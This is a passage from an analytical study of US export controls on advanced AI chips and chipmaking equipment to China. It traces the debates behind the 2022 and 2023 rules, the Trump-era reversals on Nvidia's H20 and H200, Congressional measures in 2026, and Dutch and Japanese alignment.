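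These officials' earlier publications show what some of them believed before the controls. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) urged the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chipmaking machines, materials and factory software. China was spending about $15 billion a year on chip subsidies, but only 8 percent of an initial $12.7 billion went to equipment and materials, so Chinese factories would still need foreign machines. Without them, China would have to import its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could refuse to supply dangerous users. Khan and Flynn made the same case for keeping China reliant on foreign suppliers in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*.

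Khan therefore wanted Washington to "broadly permit" chip exports to China for peaceful commercial purposes. The October 2022 rule blocked the chipmaking machines, as he had recommended, but it also blocked the best AI chips for every Chinese buyer. The published ideas pass the hoop test for the machine controls but fail it for the chip controls, so something must have changed between their publication and the rule.

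*Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan 2022), published three weeks after the rule, points to one likely cause, the revelation that the Chinese army was using shell companies to buy advanced AI chips despite long-standing bans on military sales. Khan's plan depended on telling military customers from civilian ones. If officials could not do that, they had to supply both or neither. This part of the change looks more like a response to new facts than a victory for one doctrine.

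### Compute and the case for acting early

The other likely cause was a belief that AI improves predictably as developers scale it up. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces this belief to research at Baidu and OpenAI on "scaling laws". A model's error falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. The curve is a power law, which means each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same percentage. A developer can therefore estimate how much a bigger budget will help before spending it.

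Before he joined the White House, Buchanan described AI as a "triad" of data, algorithms and compute. He argued that compute gave the United States its best lever over China, because a few countries make all the advanced chips and can stop exporting them. He thought data attracted too much attention as a possible chokepoint.

According to the Carnegie Endowment report, the NSC's technology staff assumed that compute and AI capability would rise together exponentially, so a small restriction near the start of the curve would have large effects later. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers quadruple their compute every year while controls hold Chinese developers to doubling theirs. If both start level, the Americans have 32 times as much after five years. If the controls begin a year later and both sides quadruple their compute during that year, the Americans have only 16 times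 as much at the same date.

However, scaling laws measure how well a model predicts data and do not directly measure its value to an army or an intelligence agency. Officials had to infer that value themselves, and their confidence varied. McGuire told the podcast host Sebastian Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, that some colleagues were completely convinced the scaling laws would hold, while he considered it a strong possibility. They held these views before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made them common outside the AI laboratories.

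McGuire also said that the controls looked worthwhile whether or not the theory was right. That is true only if they do the United States little harm. If a ban helped China build its own chip industry, the United States would lose sales and influence, and would gain little in return if compute mattered less than expected. The case for the controls therefore also depended on the belief that China could not replace what it lost, which the Treasury disputed.

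### The dispute between the Security Council and the Treasury

By the summer of 2021 the NSC's technology staff had set out their approach in an internal strategy paper, and the Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials, approved it. The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far they should go. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments favoured stricter controls. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more cautious, and the Treasury objected most strongly. A senior Treasury official told the Carnegie Endowment that the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview.

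Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Their officials doubted that the United States could slow China down much, and expected China to catch up anyway. They thought Washington would have more influence in future negotiations about AI if Chinese systems ran on American hardware. A ban would encourage Beijing to build its own industry, and might leave China just as capable but less dependent.

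The Treasury and its opponents disagreed about what a ban would cause, and Goldstein and Keohane expected beliefs to guide policy under this kind of uncertainty. Both sides had absorbed the darker view of China that had spread through Washington since Obama's second term, so that shared view cannot explain their disagreement. Balance-of-threat theory would look for a difference over China's intentions, but that cannot explain it either, because the Treasury also distrusted Beijing. Its officials mentioned China's theft of intellectual property and its broken promises.

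NSC officials replied that President Xi was already trying to replace American technology, so China's dependence would not last, and in the meantime the chips would help its army and its hackers. They relied on research by CSET and the AI commission, which found that China lacked the expertise to build advanced chipmaking machines. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau, similarly said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that China habitually learned a foreign technology, undercut the companies that sold it and then took over the market.

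Sheehan argues that the United States had to choose between damaging China's capabilities now and keeping leverage over it later, because chip designers, factories and toolmakers improve by working closely with one another. As long as Chinese designers could use TSMC and Chinese factories could buy foreign machines, few of them had reason to work with weaker Chinese partners, but a ban would force them to.

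The October 2022 rule tried to address this problem by cutting off more than chips and machines. It also covered the specialised components that Chinese toolmakers needed and the American engineers who worked with Chinese factories. Officials were betting that these losses would outweigh anything Chinese companies gained from working together. Sheehan expected devastating effects for one to three years but was much less certain about the following decade, when foreign suppliers might redesign their products without American parts. After Washington restricted satellite exports, the American share of the world satellite market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent ten years later.

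Biden sided with the NSC. He thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. According to The Wire China, he wanted the chip controls to be "surgical", but he told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

The split is some of the best evidence for an ideational explanation, because both groups worked for the same president and had access to the same intelligence. But it also follows departmental lines, as the Trump administration's disputes over China may have done. The CSET officials' views are easier to attribute to ideas, since they favoured restricting China's chip industry before they held jobs that might have inclined them that way. There is no comparable record of what Yellen and Adeyemo thought about chips before 2021. Departments did not fully determine their officials' views, since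 Estevez disagreed with his own secretary, Gina Raimondo, who leaned towards the Treasury. But Estevez had previously worked at the Pentagon, and that career may have shaped his views more than his office did.

### The delay until October 2022

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Principals Committee approves the strategy paper | One interview |
| Late 2021 | Officials have a first plan for the controls | One interview |
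| Early 2022 | Biden approves the controls | The Wire China's reporting |
| August 2022 | China holds military exercises around Taiwan; the administration tells Nvidia that A100 and H100 sales to China need licences | Public events; Nvidia's filing to investors |
| 16 September 2022 | National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan announces a new aim for export controls | Text of his speech |
| 7 October 2022 | The Commerce Department issues the rule | Published rule |

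The first two dates seem to come from the same person, a former senior White House official who spoke to the Carnegie Endowment on 2 September 2025. An anecdote in The Wire China supports the second date. Two people recalled that at a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why Washington should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. He meant the foreign direct product rule, which the United States applied to Russia after the invasion in February 2022.

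It is less clear why the China controls took another ten months. The Carnegie Endowment report attributes the delay to industry lobbying and the dispute between departments. But if Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, the later debate can only have concerned their details. The Wire China adds that talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly, and that Washington eventually decided to act without waiting for them.

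Nvidia's lobbying probably does not explain the delay. One NSC official described the lobbying as a "scorched-earth campaign", but officials kept the scale of their plans secret, and the 2022 controls caught the company off guard, according to The Wire China. Nvidia is unlikely to have fought hard against a rule it did not expect, so much of the campaign probably came afterwards, when officials were deciding how to tighten the rule.

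The two accounts also differ on the makers of chipmaking equipment. The Carnegie Endowment report describes them as generally more supportive of controls than chip companies were, because they depended less on China. The Wire China reports that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired a well-known Washington lobbyist's firm and sent Congress and government agencies a large number of letters complaining that the restrictions hurt them against foreign rivals. One person familiar with the talks thought the companies had cooperated just enough to persuade officials to write narrow rules, which let them keep a great deal of Chinese business. White House officials could easily have seen this cooperation as support. Industry did not stop the controls but seems to have influenced how officials wrote them.

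On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Over the next week China sent almost 200 aircraft into the island's air defence zone and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response, although China's military exercises had made it clearer that the United States needed to act quickly.

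Officials also hurried because Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. That deadline would probably have led to a decision within months even if Pelosi had not visited Taiwan. China's exercises made it look more aggressive without changing its military strength, so a balance-of-threat theorist could use them to explain the timing of the controls, but not their content, which was already planned before the exercises.

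### From a two-generation lead to the largest possible one

American regulators had long tried to keep China's chip industry about two generations behind. In March 2021 the AI commission where McGuire had worked recommended making this practice formal policy, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. Eighteen months later the White House abandoned that goal. Sullivan (2022) told a technology conference, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

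A fixed gap makes sense for a missile, which has room for only a few chips. AI developers link thousands of chips, so they can make up for older ones by using more. Under the scoring method the US government adopted in 2023, a little over three chips at the main licensing limit of 4,800 have the same total score as one H100. NSC officials feared that China would soon assemble enough older chips to match an advanced cluster, especially if its government was willing to ignore the cost and find the electricity. A wider gap would force China to buy, connect and power more chips.

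If enough old chips can replace new ones, a lead of any size makes a powerful model more expensive but cannot stop a determined government from training one. McGuire accepted this when he told Mallaby that the controls would hurt China more over time, as the best models came to need more chips. It also explains why officials began to worry about data centres outside China. One of them compared the policy to a "nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

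Sullivan's second argument was that the controls imposed on Russia in early 2022 had done it enormous harm. He said they showed that such measures could weaken an adversary's armed forces over time, as well as keep it from getting technology in the first place. He had less than seven months of evidence, from a country with a far smaller chip industry than China's. The plan for China had also helped inspire the controls on Russia, which Sullivan then cited as proof that strict controls worked.

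Days after the rule came out, Sullivan publicly adopted the slogan "small yard, high fence", which Mastanduno reads as a promise to spare trade without military relevance. Seeking the largest possible lead means stricter controls, but not necessarily controls on more goods. But advanced chips have uses throughout an economy, so restricting even a few of them can do wide damage.

According to Bradford and colleagues, officials said they wanted to deny China the chips behind its military modernisation, its surveillance systems and its broader economy. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, told Palmer that the technologies in which Washington had decided China should not advance would also drive future growth (*'An Act of War'*, 2023). A relative-gains theorist would expect a leading state to worry about a rival's growth as well as its weapons. The slogan implied a narrower aim, and a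 former senior intelligence official complained to the Carnegie Endowment that it meant "too many things to too many people", even inside the administration.

### The tightening of October 2023

The departments resumed their argument in 2023, when they had to decide how to treat the slower chips Nvidia had designed for China. Raimondo's Commerce Department proposed letting the company sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the three other agencies involved refused, one person told The Wire China. Raimondo supported other parts of the tightening, including extending the controls to the foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China. But she remained sceptical of the larger effort to hold China back, which she called "a fool's errand" in December 2024.

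The rule of 17 October 2023 restricted the A800, the H800 and some powerful gaming chips. It still permitted Nvidia's H20, and McGuire later called this an oversight.

Even after seeing a year of results and the release of ChatGPT, the Commerce Department and the security agencies still disagreed about how much to let Nvidia sell, so a lack of information was probably not the main cause of their dispute. Their different beliefs could explain why it lasted, and so could the Commerce Department's responsibility for American business.

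### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Gupta and Reddie think the whole policy rests on a mistake they call the "LLM mirage", after the large language models behind systems like ChatGPT. In their account, officials began with the reasonable idea that the most advanced AI research needs a lot of compute, but then came to treat compute as a measure of how dangerous an AI system is. The government never settled what it meant by turning AI into a weapon, which is hard to define and even harder to detect. Chips are easy to count and license, so restricting them became the goal in itself.

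Their best examples are small military systems that do not require frontier compute. Ukraine's armed forces use AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times weaker than Nvidia's H200. A dataset of Chinese origin called Zhousidun is designed to train a model to find radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

These cases show that chip controls miss some weapons, but compute may still matter for the uses that worried the NSC, such as cyberattacks and battlefield planning. Gupta and Reddie also cite DeepSeek's R1, but it was trained on H800s, so it may show only that the first limit was set in the wrong place. The October 2022 rule came before ChatGPT and also covered supercomputers, whose role in nuclear weapons research was well known.

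The critique is more useful as a clue to why officials found the idea attractive. Buchanan recommended compute as a lever partly because the United States and its friends controlled the supply of chips. McGuire told The Wire China that his circle had noticed the chokepoint and then seen the Trump administration prove that American law could exploit it against Huawei. The scaling laws pass Jacobs's test of an independent origin because they came from AI laboratories. Their appeal in Washington was only partly independent, because they made a tool the government already had look much more valuable.

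### How much power explains, and how much to trust the interviews

Material pressure explains much of the decision. Biden's officials concluded in early 2021 that the United States could fall behind China technologically by 2030 and might lose a war to it before then. The Pentagon worried that China's army was catching up. American companies held key positions in the supply chain, and the departments agreed that some controls were necessary. Without those conditions, the CSET officials would not have found a willing audience or had an effective tool.

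Power does less to explain the choice Biden faced. The Treasury and the NSC both wanted to preserve American influence over China, and both plans relied on the same chokepoint. The NSC wanted to close it at once, while the Treasury wanted to keep China dependent on it. A realist could argue that it was rational to use the chokepoint early because it would lose its value as China's industry improved. But Treasury officials also expected China to improve, and concluded from this that a ban would achieve little.

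The rule gives some evidence of what its designers believed. Its link-speed condition exempted chips that work alone, which makes little sense if the aim was a general attack on China's economy, but much more sense if the danger comes from thousands of chips working together. The condition fits the belief about AI training, but it would also fit older fears about supercomputers for weapons research.

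The interviews call for more caution. The Carnegie Endowment researchers spoke to officials between August and December 2025, after three years of rapid progress in AI and while the Trump administration was loosening some of the controls. By then, people who had bet on compute in 2021 had good reason to present that bet as central to the policy. The Carnegie report itself warns of possible "self-aggrandizements". Its notes on the making of the chip controls appear to cite only five interviewees, one of them from the Treasury, and that one person attributed the dispute to worldviews. The Wire China's article is not a fully independent check, because the Carnegie report cites it repeatedly and thanks several officials who appear in both accounts.

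Public documents from the time give compute a smaller role. Khan listed AI alongside 5G networks, hypersonic missiles, codebreaking and nuclear weapons as reasons to control advanced chips. In his speech, Sullivan named algorithms and large datasets along with hardware as sources of progress, and did not mention scaling laws. Officials may have kept their reasoning quiet to avoid alerting Beijing. The internal strategy paper of 2021 would be much better evidence than their later memories, because it was written before they knew how quickly AI would improve.

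## Why American policy changed after January 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend its chip controls to most of the world. Less than a year later, President Trump offered China the Nvidia H200, which has the same processing score as the H100 that Biden's officials had rushed to keep from China in 2022. The balance of power had barely changed. American companies still designed the best AI chips, though China had, if anything, come closer to them. If Washington was fighting a preventive economic war, as one theory holds, China's progress should have made American policy stricter.

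### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to almost any country, but relaxed this requirement depending on the country's tier. The 18 partner countries could buy freely, while China and Russia could expect refusal. Each country in the middle tier had a national allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027. Small orders did not count towards this allowance, and approved data-centre companies had separate allowances.

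The allowances took the thinking behind the 2022 controls a step further, because they counted chips even in friendly countries.

Two days before the 15 May compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would burden American companies and demote dozens of friendly countries to second-class status. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and partner governments had protested, and the administration never fully worked out the replacement it promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, as part of its rule on remote access. The bureau kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing in force for every destination, so Washington still has the legal reach it would need to restore the limits on friendly buyers.

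The Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, and the November 2026 rule removed that category from the control list. The bureau can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip.

### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration began by tightening the controls on China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 there. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In mid-July the company said officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

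No published regulation sets out this arrangement. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected the money but had issued no rule requiring it. Such a rule would have been hard to defend in court, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications.

The H200 decision is better documented. According to a briefing on the legal news site JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to China, and AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000. The H200 scores more than three times the ordinary limit, while the H20 scores about half of it, so this was a much larger concession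 than the one in August. Nvidia's main chips from the newer Blackwell generation score too high to qualify.

The rule requires that the chip already be on sale in the United States, that the seller certify that American customers will not face shortages, and that China receive no more than half the volume sold to American buyers. According to the BIS announcement, the Chinese purchaser must also screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that officials still presume denial for chips exported from any country other than the United States.

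TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before it can send them to China. Washington charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This solves the legal problem with the fee, because the chips are taxed as imports rather than exports.

### The affiliates rule and the truce

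On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It would have applied to thousands of Chinese companies at once, but not to Honor, which Huawei had sold outright.

On 9 October China announced its broadest rare-earth controls. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, then met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October. From 10 November both governments suspended their new measures for a year.

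The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect and moved the end date to 10 January 2027. The notice cites the bureau's legal authority but gives no policy reason. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported the same day that Beijing would suspend its own controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, and that the commerce ministry attributed this to the eighth round of trade talks. The matching dates are strong evidence of a bargain. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) interprets the American extension the same way.

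### What reached China

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them there. On 17 November, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing Nvidia's market. The phrase could refer to the American or the Chinese government.

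Beijing had by then restricted imports of the H200. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Chinese policy was keeping these chips out of the mainland. Nvidia's $2.4 billion cannot include all of them, since that would put the price at $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Nvidia must have recorded most of the sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them.

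### Four explanations and what they predict

The changes could reflect a new belief about how to handle China, pressure from Nvidia, China's control of rare earths, or the way Trump makes decisions. The predictions in the table are inferences from each explanation.

| Explanation | What should come before a policy change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that dependence is safer than denial | New officials or a new doctrine | Washington restricts trade that would keep China dependent |
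| Nvidia's lobbying and revenue | Meetings, spending and a large potential loss | Heavy lobbying fails, or policy moves against the company |
| Chinese leverage over rare earths | A Chinese restriction, followed by matching concessions | Washington gives China something it did not want |
| Transactional president, weak National Security Council | A personal announcement before officials have written a rule | The council makes policy and the president follows it |

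### The belief in keeping China dependent

Official statements suggest that policy changed because of a change in belief. Lutnick appealed to the new belief when he defended the H20 sales in July 2025, and in January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Yellen's Treasury had made much the same case under Biden and lost to the NSC, so the idea passes the hoop test. But this doesn't explain why an argument that failed in 2021 succeeded in 2025.

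The change of president, though an obvious explanation, fits the dates badly. The same administration restricted the H20 in April and reversed itself in July, with Lutnick as commerce secretary both times. Nine days after Nvidia announced the reversal, the White House published an AI action plan that called for denying adversaries advanced computing power. Officials could reconcile the plan with the reversal by selling only chips well behind the best. The H20 fit that description, but the H200 fits it less convincingly.

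The strategy also required China to want the chips. When the January rule appeared, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had described China as "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing American strategy. The bureau issued the rule anyway. Officials might have wanted to leave the offer open because they believed in dependence, or only because they wanted to satisfy Nvidia.

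The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that Washington wants to keep China dependent on American chips. A Chinese company that rents American chips in a foreign data centre is more dependent than one that owns them, because the supplier can cut off its access. If dependence were the goal, Washington should have preferred renting to selling, but it restricted renting while still allowing Nvidia to apply for licences to sell. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, on the ground that they do not pose the same security threat. This follows the older reasoning for export controls, which was to deny China computing power for military purposes.

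### Nvidia's lobbying and its revenue

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on 10 July 2025, four days before the company announced the H20 reversal. The two met again on 3 December, five days before the H200 announcement, and AsiaOne says that decision followed months of lobbying. Nvidia also won in Congress that winter. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Lawmakers dropped it from the annual defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, put the company's spending at $5 million. The January rule's condition about American customers resembles a mild version of his bill.

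Nvidia's money and arguments cannot by themselves explain why the outcome changed in July, because both were present throughout. The company had lobbied the Biden administration hard, with much less success. Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club in early April 2025, and the H20 restriction still followed within days. Huang's access to a president willing to overrule his own officials explains more.

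Nvidia's shrinking share of revenue from China provides a further test of this explanation. China accounted for about 13 percent of its sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. If the explanation is right, Nvidia should fight export controls less now that it has so little revenue at stake. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks complained that Huang now claimed to support legislation he had spent millions opposing.

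Krebs and Jackson's theory of rhetorical coercion would instead attribute Huang's change of position to political pressure. By then he was under investigation over export controls and had few publicly acceptable arguments left against them. The falling revenue and the political pressure came at the same time, so his change of position cannot show which one mattered.

### Rare earths as leverage

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, in response to American tariffs. Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. In July Lutnick said that the H20 sales were part of the trade deal under which China would resume supplies. He thus gave two reasons for the decision in the same week, and his statements support the leverage explanation as much as the explanation based on a belief in dependence.

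The affiliates rule is a clearer case, and Chinese leverage explains it better than any of the alternatives. Washington published the rule, China retaliated within ten days, and both sides suspended their measures on the same date. A year later, both extended a suspension by two months. The rule covered every kind of controlled product, so Nvidia had no special stake in it, and officials did not argue that selling to the subsidiaries of listed companies would keep China dependent.

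This explanation is also material, even though the military balance had not changed. In the condition B + C > L, China's rare-earth controls made retaliation more damaging to the United States, which raised L without changing the security benefit B. Farrell and Newman's framework easily accounts for this once China also holds a chokepoint.

The H200 decision is harder to explain as part of a bargain with China. It could have been a delayed concession, since Trump announced it five weeks after his summit with Xi. But China then limited purchases of the chip, so the decision is poor evidence that China had demanded it. China had pressed Washington over a different product, high-bandwidth memory.

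Washington still took some action against Chinese companies despite China's leverage. The remote-access rule took effect ten days after the truce was extended. China's position in rare earths seems to have protected it from one very broad rule but not from narrower ones.

### A president who makes deals

Trump announced the H200 sales five weeks before any rule allowed them, and he attached a price. He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. He did not list dependence among these reasons, though Kessler mentioned something close to it. The sums were small for a government. The tariff could have raised at most about $600 million from Nvidia's licensed sales that quarter, which is 25% of $2.4 billion.

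Trump weakened the National Security Council, where the 2022 controls had begun, and this removed an obstacle to loosening them. In early April 2025 he dismissed the council's senior director for technology, but the administration restricted the H20 after that, so the loss of one prominent official did not immediately soften the policy. In May he removed his national security adviser, gave the job to his secretary of state and sent away much of the council's staff. The administration reversed the H20 restriction two months later.

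By November 2026 the National Security Council (NSC) was active again. In its press release on the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. Agencies rarely credit others with their own regulations, and Commerce may have wanted to shift responsibility for a rule that industry disliked. If the description is accurate, the Treasury went from resisting controls in 2021 to helping write them under different leaders in a new administration, which weakens the idea that a department's duties determine its view.

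A willingness to trade security measures for other things is itself an idea about what export controls are for. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, told Chinese officials in 2023 that national security was not negotiable. China had already imposed controls on gallium and germanium by then, and Biden's government did not relax its chip rules in exchange for relief. Magnets later gave Beijing more leverage, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, Chinese pressure could get a rule suspended only if the American president was willing to negotiate over it, and both that leverage and that willingness were new in 2025.

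The four explanations therefore apply to different decisions. Leverage mainly explains the truce, which was possible because Trump bargains over controls. For the H200, the evidence favours Nvidia's access to Trump and his liking for a deal with a visible return. The H20 reversal has too many plausible causes to attribute it to one, and the argument about dependence looks more like a readily available justification than the reason for the change. Minutes of the White House discussions in July and December 2025 could overturn that judgement.

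### Congress in December 2026

Opposition to the sales grew in both parties in Congress during 2026. By July, lawmakers were trying to attach three chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senate Democrats held a news conference on Trump's approach to Xi when the two leaders met in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

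A scandal then sped up the push for new chip restrictions, though it explains the timing of that push better than its content. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the measures gained momentum after revelations about Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the affair. However, Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's provisions as generally anticipated, and a rule this detailed probably took longer to write than the few days since Huang's resignation. The bills had also been in preparation for months, according to *New export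 controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures for the first time on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal describes his approval as the last that the package needed. The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December, before either chamber had voted on it. It contains:

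- the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips;
- the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track advanced chips after export;
- a softened version of the MATCH Act, which concerns allies' chipmaking equipment.

It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, which the department had just done by regulation. A later administration could withdraw the regulation on its own but would need Congress to change the law.

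Public opinion gave lawmakers little reason to hesitate. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute in which 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 percent opposed them. Banks claimed more than 60 percent support, which is closer to the 64 percent who chose preventing a Chinese military advantage over letting American firms sell abroad. In securitisation theory's terms, these answers are better evidence than anything from 2022 that an audience accepted the threat. But Trump had approved H200 sales without that audience's support, and under the bill they could continue under licence unless Congress objected. The bill's outright ban covers the Blackwell generation, which the January rule had already excluded, so the ban would mainly stop Trump from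 offering those chips in a later deal.

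## Whether the Netherlands and Japan were pressed or persuaded

American pressure strongly influenced when the Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking equipment, but both governments already regarded China as a security risk, and both insisted on writing the rules themselves. The arrangement held while the controls cost their companies little. The MATCH Act would cost ASML much more and also take the decision away from the Dutch government, so it is hard to tell whether the government minds the financial loss or the loss of control more.

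### The machine ASML never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 how the United States stopped the sale. The Commerce Department first looked for a way to block it directly. American law covered foreign goods bound for China if American parts made up more than 25 percent of their value, but the department's audit found that ASML's machine was below that threshold. American officials therefore had to ask the Dutch to stop the sale, and held at least four rounds of talks with them. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what could happen if China acquired the technology. Soon afterwards his government decided not to renew ASML's licence.

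This case best supports the persuasion explanation, because Washington had no clear legal power over the machine and offered information instead. But an ally that relies on American military protection can read an intelligence report as evidence about China or as a sign of how much Washington cares.

The Dutch also had their own reasons to worry about China. Their civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, called China the greatest threat in economic espionage in its annual report for 2018, which came out less than three months before Rutte's visit. But American lobbying had started the year before, and the AIVD was worried about China stealing Dutch secrets, which is a different problem from China buying Dutch machines.

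### The understanding of January 2023

The October 2022 controls made Washington more dependent on its allies. American companies lead in several kinds of chipmaking equipment, but in 2019 Dutch and Japanese firms supplied more than 99 percent of the world's steppers and scanners, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* argues that Washington wanted both governments to stop sales of advanced steppers and scanners to China. Washington also wanted them to keep their companies out of the markets American firms had just left.

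Those markets were tempting to Dutch and Japanese companies, which had seen little point in spending billions to compete with American leaders in fields such as etching or deposition (adding thin layers of material to a chip). With the Americans gone, a company that developed a substitute might have had China to itself, and could later have used the profits to challenge American firms elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. For the two governments, the loss L in the condition B + C > L therefore included future business as well as current sales.

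The three governments reached an agreement in late January 2023 but published no terms. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since they still had details to settle. CSIS attributes the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation. It also notes that the Dutch could tighten their policy without publishing anything, for example by moving from case-by-case review of licence applications to a presumption of denial.

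Washington treated the two countries as partners whose consent it needed. It restricted its own companies first, partly to show that it was willing to bear the costs it would ask allies to bear. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told the newspaper NRC in November 2022 that her country would not copy the American measures one for one, and it did not. CSIS expected the agreement to cover all immersion lithography, in which light passes through a film of water to print finer patterns, but the Dutch rule covered only the newer immersion machines.

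### Dutch rules from 2023 to 2025

In a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, Schreinemacher justified the rule on grounds of national and international security and listed three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as foreign weapons, avoiding long-term strategic dependence on others, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The third aim is as much commercial as military. The letter named neither China nor ASML. ASML said it did not expect the rule to have a material effect on its financial outlook.

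The rule took effect in September, but the Dutch let ASML deliver some of the newer machines until the end of the year. Shortly before that deadline, they revoked part of a licence for two models. Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked ASML to cancel some of the shipments, so Washington was still intervening in individual sales months after the Dutch adopted their own rule.

In October 2023 the United States also claimed jurisdiction over some of the older immersion machines that the Dutch had left out. It dropped the 25 percent test for those going to advanced Chinese factories, so a single American part was enough. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, recalls that the Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023 but still introduced its own controls and tightened them several times.

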